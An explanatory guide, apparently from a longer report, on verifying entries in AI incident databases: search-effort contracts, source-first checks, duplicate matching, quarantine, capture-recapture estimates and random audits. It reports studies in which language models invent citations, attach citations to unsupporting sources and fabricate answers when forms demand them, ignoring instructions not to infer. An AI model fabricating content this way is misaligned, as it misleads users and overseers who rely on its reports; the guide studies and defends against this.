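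Target counts lead to invented and padded entries because they fix how many events people must find, and people can't control how many exist. A funder can instead fix the amount of searching. For example, a contract could require a team to search 40 named newspapers, court databases and regulators' websites in six languages for every month of two years, and to record the results of all searches, including those that find nothing. The team would fulfil the contract by completing those searches, even if it found only 320 incidents. Records of empty searches are also useful because they show where someone has already looked.

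People can also fake effort. DeMatteis and colleagues list made-up attempts to contact a household among the things survey interviewers falsify, and a compiler could likewise claim to have searched an archive without opening it. A false search record makes the database look more thorough than it is, but it does less harm than a false incident because it doesn't add an event that never happened, and a reviewer can test it by repeating the search.

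A funder who still wants a number can make it an upper limit. "Up to 500 incidents" lets the team plan its time and stop at 320. Paying by the hour also helps, for the same reason it seems to help with interviewers. A compiler who spends a day establishing that two entries describe the same event is paid for that day, even though the total falls by one.

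## Checks that keep invented and padded entries out

A contract that pays for searching removes the main reason to pad, but compilers can still misread articles, trust chatbots and enter the same event twice. The procedure below starts with the quickest checks, so that nobody spends half an hour reading about an event whose source does not exist.

| Step | What goes in | What it catches | What it misses |
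|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect the source before writing | A lead, then a saved page and the passage that establishes the event | Events that a person or chatbot made up or misremembered | Sources that are themselves wrong |
| 2. Check by machine | The address, quotation and date | Made-up links, altered quotations, mistyped dates | Genuine quotations that do not support the entry |
| 3. Have a person compare passage and entry | The passage and the draft entry | Exaggeration, and tests or hazards relabelled as events | Misreadings that the writer and checker share |
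| 4. Search for duplicates | The draft and all existing entries | Repetition and splitting | Accounts of one event that have few details in common |
| 5. Quarantine failures | Leads that failed any step | Unsupported leads that would otherwise enter the total | True events that nobody goes back to |
| 6. Publish rejections and merges | Each decision and its reason | Wrong decisions that an outsider notices | Wrong decisions that nobody looks at |
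| 7. Audit a random sample | Accepted entries | Errors that got through the other steps | Rare errors |

### Collecting the source first

A compiler who writes an entry and then looks for a source may settle for any page on the right topic, and language models can do something similar. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss on a model that retrieves documents before it answers. They found that the model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. A well-formed citation is therefore not evidence that the model took the claim from the cited source.

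This mistake is much harder to make if the compiler saves the page, copies the passage and writes the entry from it. It can still happen, because people also make claims that their sources don't support. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a ledger that ties each quantitative claim to a word-for-word quotation, with software that blocks publication until every claim has one. Five of the 15 claims in the first draft failed, one because the source contradicted it and four because they were broader than the evidence. Fifteen claims is a small sample, but these errors occurred even though the author had read the papers and was under no deadline.

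Atherton and McGregor allow editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) to use AI tools, and used such tools themselves to help draft their guide. Besides opening every source that a tool cites, AIID's editors must:

- search the incident list, the pages for the people and companies involved, likely aliases and, where available, an export of the database before deciding that an event is missing from it;
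- check that the source says AI generated the material, and not just that somebody suspected it, altered it digitally or ran it through an unreliable detector;
- separate what the source reports from what they infer, and attribute or omit the inferences;
- confirm that every developer, deployer, harmed party and system is in the correct field;
- reread the final title and description against the baseline source.

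The rules do not require editors to record which parts of an entry an AI tool drafted. Such a record would be useful because an auditor could compare error rates in text drafted with and without AI.

### What software can check

A simple program, without a language model, can open the web address of an entry's source, search the page for the quotation and check that the entry's date appears there. Searching for the quotation is the most useful check, because some websites respond to a bad address with an ordinary page that loads without an error. A person has to decide whether the date is that of the event or of the article.

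A web address that does not open may still have belonged to a real source. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that between 5.4% and 18.5% of the web addresses that models cited did not open, depending on the model, while 3.0% to 13.3% were classed as hallucinated. For OpenAI's deep research tool, 10.1% did not open but only 3.5% were classed as hallucinated, so most of the failures seem to have had another cause, such as a page that had moved.

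The automatic verification in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) matched people's labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because the software could not distinguish a citation that did not exist from one its sources did not cover. The researchers passed 31,980 doubtful citations to a language model with web search, but accepted those the software had marked as real without checking them again. This had worked on earlier data but failed on the new set. Compilers should therefore have a person check the failures and a sample of the passes.

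### Whether the passage supports the entry

A working link is little evidence that a claim is right. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, built a test report with 624 cited claims, many of them deliberately wrong. The links opened in 98.4% of cases, but the sources supported only 18.4% of the claims. For example, one claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. The deliberate errors make the gap artificially large, but a real database could also contain working links to sources that don't support its claims.

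Language models can check whether a source supports a claim, but not yet well enough to decide alone. Leung and colleagues tested eight models on their report. *GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 models that could search the web whether each of 100 references was valid. *GANDR* (2026) compared a tool's verdicts on legal claims with those of two law-trained annotators.

| Test | What the software judged | Result |
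|---|---|---|
| *GhostCite* | Whether a reference was valid | 38% correct on average (guessing would give 50%) |
| *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* | Whether a citation was real | 46% agreement with people |
| *GANDR* | Which of four verdicts on support applied | 45.8% agreement with people; kappa 0.275 |
| Leung and colleagues | Whether a source supported a claim | F1 of 0.65 to 0.75; kappa 0.58 to 0.70 |

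F1 combines the share of a model's accepted claims that are supported with the share of all supported claims that the model accepts. If both shares are 75%, F1 is 0.75. One in four of the claims the model accepts is unsupported, and it rejects one in four of the supported claims.

The tests used different tasks, so their results can't be used to rank the tools. An overall score also may not show that a model errs mostly in one direction. The best model in *GhostCite* scored 56% by rejecting all 50 invalid references and 44 of the 50 valid ones. A compiler who relied on it would discard most of a sound database. In *GANDR*, the tool and the annotators often agreed that a claim lacked full support but chose different labels for the problem, so asking only whether a claim is fully supported might improve agreement.

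*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that checking whether a source supports a legal claim remained difficult even when the software already had the correct source. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) recommends treating any single verifier's verdict as uncertain.

Editors can at least use disagreement between models to decide what to read first. Leung and colleagues had six models label the 624 claims before a person reviewed them. The models were unanimous on support for 509 claims. On the other 115, no model matched the reviewer's decision more than 67% of the time. The reviewer confirmed the unanimous labels, but had seen them before judging the claims.

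In a database of a few hundred entries, a person can read every quoted passage. The reader should be someone other than the entry's writer, and should check whether the passage itself establishes the event, the AI's part in it, the harm and the date. This review also catches composite narratives, which pass every automated check because the article and the quotation are both real.

### Searching for duplicates

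Records of the same aircraft accident are fairly easy to match because every aircraft has a registration mark. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) combines accident records from 128 sources and identifies 77.5% of its 279,485 occurrences by registration and date. AI incidents have no equivalent identifier, and reports of the same event can look quite different. After a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, one headline said that 54 workers had been treated and another that 24 had gone to hospital.

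That example comes from *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025), which tested software for linking new reports to existing AIID incidents. The software ranks the incidents by how similar their text is to the report's. The test used 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from an October 2024 snapshot.

| Method | Correct incident among the top three |
|---|---|
| Best language-based model, title and text | 98.2% |
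| Same model, title only | 77.2% |
| Standard word-matching method, title and text | 58.4% |

The paper's other scores imply that the best model ranked the correct incident first about 95% of the time. In a second test, the researchers added training reports in date order. Top-three accuracy was 92.1% with the first 571 reports and 95.3% with all 2,855, although it fell to 88.3% in between.

These are good results for a tool that suggests matches. But every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database, so the test did not measure whether the software can recognise a new event. If a report described a new event, the software would still rank the existing incidents, and a hurried editor could wrongly attach the report to one of them. The database has also grown since the test, and Russo and colleagues have not tried the software in AIID's live workflow.

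An editor should therefore make the final decision. AIID already has this rule for merging duplicate records of people and organisations, and its guide limits similarity scores to triage. A company and its product can have nearly the same name, and editors cannot undo a merge through the ordinary interface.

Splitting is easier to detect, because a program can list all entries that cite the same passage for an editor to review.

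### Quarantine and public decisions

The label on a quarantined lead should show which step the lead failed, because the remedies differ. A dead link may need only an archived copy, but a story that identifies no victim needs new reporting.

When compilers discard records that fail their checks without reporting it, outsiders cannot review those exclusions. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* drops records without a usable date, and only its internal build log shows how many. When two authorities classify the same event differently, the published record keeps only one classification, so readers cannot see the disagreement.

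A public list of rejected entries also stops old errors from returning. If the list includes the US Air Force drone test that never took place, and gives the reason for rejecting it, the next compiler who finds a 2023 article about the test can leave it out. The list should omit the names of private individuals, because most of the claims on it are unsupported.

### Estimating how many events remain

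These checks can show that an entry is sound, but not how many events the compilers have still to find. Two independent searches can provide an estimate. Suppose one search finds 240 events and the other 200, with 150 on both lists. The second search found 150 of the first one's 240 events, or 62.5%. If it found the same share of all events, its 200 events are 62.5% of the total:

*estimated total = 240 × 200 / 150 = 320*

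Together the searches found 240 + 200 − 150 = 290 different events, so about 30 of the estimated 320 remain to be found. Chance alone gives that total a 95% range of about 305 to 335. On this estimate, the team in the earlier example cannot honestly deliver 500 entries.

Researchers call this method capture-recapture because ecologists use it to count animals. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* compared official and church records of deaths. It calculated the missing deaths directly, by multiplying the number found only in official records by the number found only in church records, then dividing by the number found in both. Here that gives 90 × 50 / 150 = 30.

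The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **The searches are independent.** An event's presence on one list does not make it more or less likely to be on the other.
- **Every event is equally easy to find.** A robotaxi crash in San Francisco and a wrongly stopped welfare payment in a small town must have the same chance.
- **The scope is the same.** Both searches cover the same period, places and kinds of event.
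- **The matching is correct.** If the team failed to recognise 30 of the shared events, the overlap would fall to 120 and the estimate would rise to 400.

The first two assumptions are the hardest to defend. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of deaths at work in Norway, notes that neither can be tested directly. If being in one source makes a case more likely to be in the other, the estimate is too low. This can happen when the police and labour inspectors learn of a death and the doctor who examines the body then hears about it too.

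Two searches for AI incidents will probably both favour famous cases, which has the same effect. The table shows an extreme example that produces exactly the same search results.

| | Famous events | Obscure events | All events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real number | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Found by the first search | 180 | 60 | 240 |
| Found by the second search | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Found by both | 144 | 6 | 150 |
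| Estimated total | 200 | 400 | 320 |

In this case the true total is 600, nearly twice the estimate. The team could honestly reach 500, but only with a new kind of search that finds obscure events. The estimate of 320 is therefore best read as a probable minimum and a guide to what searches like these can find. The team can use it to justify returning fewer entries than the target, but not to justify padding, because every further entry needs a source whether 30 events remain or 310.

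Estimating the two groups separately gives the right answer here, but the estimate for obscure events is based on only six matches. Two more matches would have lowered that estimate from 400 to 300.

The two searchers should not see each other's lists until both have finished. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) showed that standard estimates can be seriously biased when one source refers cases directly to another. The same could happen if both searchers start from AIID. The researchers in Bohol combined two sets of official records that depended on each other, then compared the result with the church's records. An incident team could similarly combine two searches of English-language news and compare the result with a search of court records.

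A third search also helps. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because it takes a third to assess how far two depend on each other. Even then, the estimated number of missing entries can vary with the statistical model. In a literature review described in *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics*, one model estimated 82 missing articles and another 127.

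The estimate covers only publicly reported events, because the team cannot find a harm that no newspaper, court or company has mentioned, however many searches it makes. Like the singleton estimate for missing categories, this estimate applies only to the kinds of source searched.

### Auditing a random sample

After the team finishes, an auditor should draw entries at random and repeat the source, support and duplicate checks without seeing the earlier decisions. The auditor's pay should not depend on the size of the database or on how many errors the audit finds.

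If 5% of entries are unsupported, an auditor who checks a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one of them. If only 1% are unsupported, the chance of finding none is 55%, and the auditor would need to check about 300 entries to reduce that to 5%.

Suppose three of the 60 entries fail. The best estimate of the failure rate is 5%, but the sample is small, so the auditor should also report a range. The Wilson interval is suitable for small samples, and Kumar and colleagues use it for the shares in the Agent Incident Registry. With *p* as the share that failed, *n* as the sample size and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

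*[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)*

If three of 60 sampled entries fail the check, the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate is about 1.7% to 13.7%. A database of 500 entries could therefore contain from about 9 to 68 unsupported ones. The more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts a margin of error from the observed rate of 5%, would give a lower limit below zero. Even if none of the 60 entries fail, the Wilson interval runs up to 6%.

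The auditor must also look beyond each entry's own source. In the earlier example, 36% of the 500 entries were padding. An auditor who only compared entries with their sources would find a failure rate of about 10%, from the 50 relabelled or invented entries, and would miss the 130 that came from splitting and repetition.

### What should follow a failed audit

The team should decide what counts as a failed audit before the auditor draws the sample, since almost any result can look acceptable afterwards. If three of 60 sampled entries fail, deleting those three is not enough, because at the same rate the 440 entries outside the sample would contain about 22 more.

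The team should next find out whether the failures have anything in common. If one compiler, source or AI tool produced all three, someone should check every other entry from that origin. The Baltimore survey team did this with its six suspect interviewers. If the failures have nothing in common, the team should recheck the whole database.

The response to a failed check should also depend on the type of failure. A dead link may need only a saved copy, and an exaggerated summary needs correcting. An invented event is far more serious, and even one should lead to a check of everything the same compiler or tool contributed.

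Until the team has finished, it should publish the audit result beside the total, for example "500 entries, of which an estimated 5% are unsupported (95% interval 1.7% to 13.7%)". Once it has finished, an auditor should draw a fresh sample, because rechecking the original 60 entries would show only that the team had corrected the ones it knew about.

### Writing the assignment

A funder can put most of this into the instructions. The following wording replaces a quota with a search effort and an evidence rule:

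> Search the listed newspapers, court databases and regulators' websites for every month of the two years, in the six listed languages. Enter an event only after opening a source and copying the passage that establishes it. Put other leads in quarantine and state what is missing. You may return any number of entries, including none. If you return fewer than 500, explain why and include the searches that found nothing. We will pay the same hourly rate for accepted entries, rejected leads and empty searches, once a reviewer has repeated a sample of your work.

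The last sentence ties payment to verified work rather than to a high total. The reasons for a shortfall can help the funder decide what to do next. If most rejected leads lack a date, the funder might pay for archive access, but if most are duplicates, further searching may not be worth the money.

Instructions to language models need extra care, because a form can require an answer even when the instructions do not. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave 13 models questions they could not answer from the material provided, such as the mood of replies to a post when no replies were visible. When answering in ordinary text, GPT-5.5 acknowledged the missing data 98% of the time. When the form had required fields, ten of the 13 models made something up every time. Requiring a minimum number of items in a list caused the same problem.

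A compiler should therefore avoid asking a model for "at least 20 incidents" or giving it a form that requires a date and a source. Allowing a "not found" answer is better, but not sufficient. All nine open-weight models that Usman tested ignored an "insufficient evidence" option, and four of six models inferred an answer despite a direct instruction not to. It may help to ask the model first, in ordinary text, whether the source establishes an event, and to use the form only if it does. The machine and human checks are still necessary.

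### What checking costs

If an editor needs 15 minutes to compare an entry with its source and search for duplicates, checking the 148 entries that AIID gained between May and July 2026 would take 37 hours. The OECD's monitor, AIM, gains about 22 entries a day, which would take one person five and a half hours a day to check. Checking its roughly 18,935 existing entries would take more than 4,700 hours, or between two and three years of full-time work. It is therefore realistic for people to check every entry in a curated database and every new entry in AIM. For AIM's older entries, an audit of 300 would take 75 hours and give a useful estimate of the error rate.

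Strict checks also reject some true events. Software may be unable to get past a paywall, or a local newspaper may have deleted the only article about a case. Leaving such a case out of the total is usually a smaller mistake than including a false one, because a compiler can add the case when evidence appears, whereas a false entry may spread into copies and published figures. But an engineer studying how systems fail could miss a useful warning, so the quarantine list should be searchable.

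An auditor can estimate how many quarantined leads could have been documented by drawing a sample of, say, 30 and spending an hour on each. If the auditor can document ten of them, the team is giving up too early and needs more time to look for sources. Loosening the evidence rule instead would also admit the 20 leads the auditor couldn't document.
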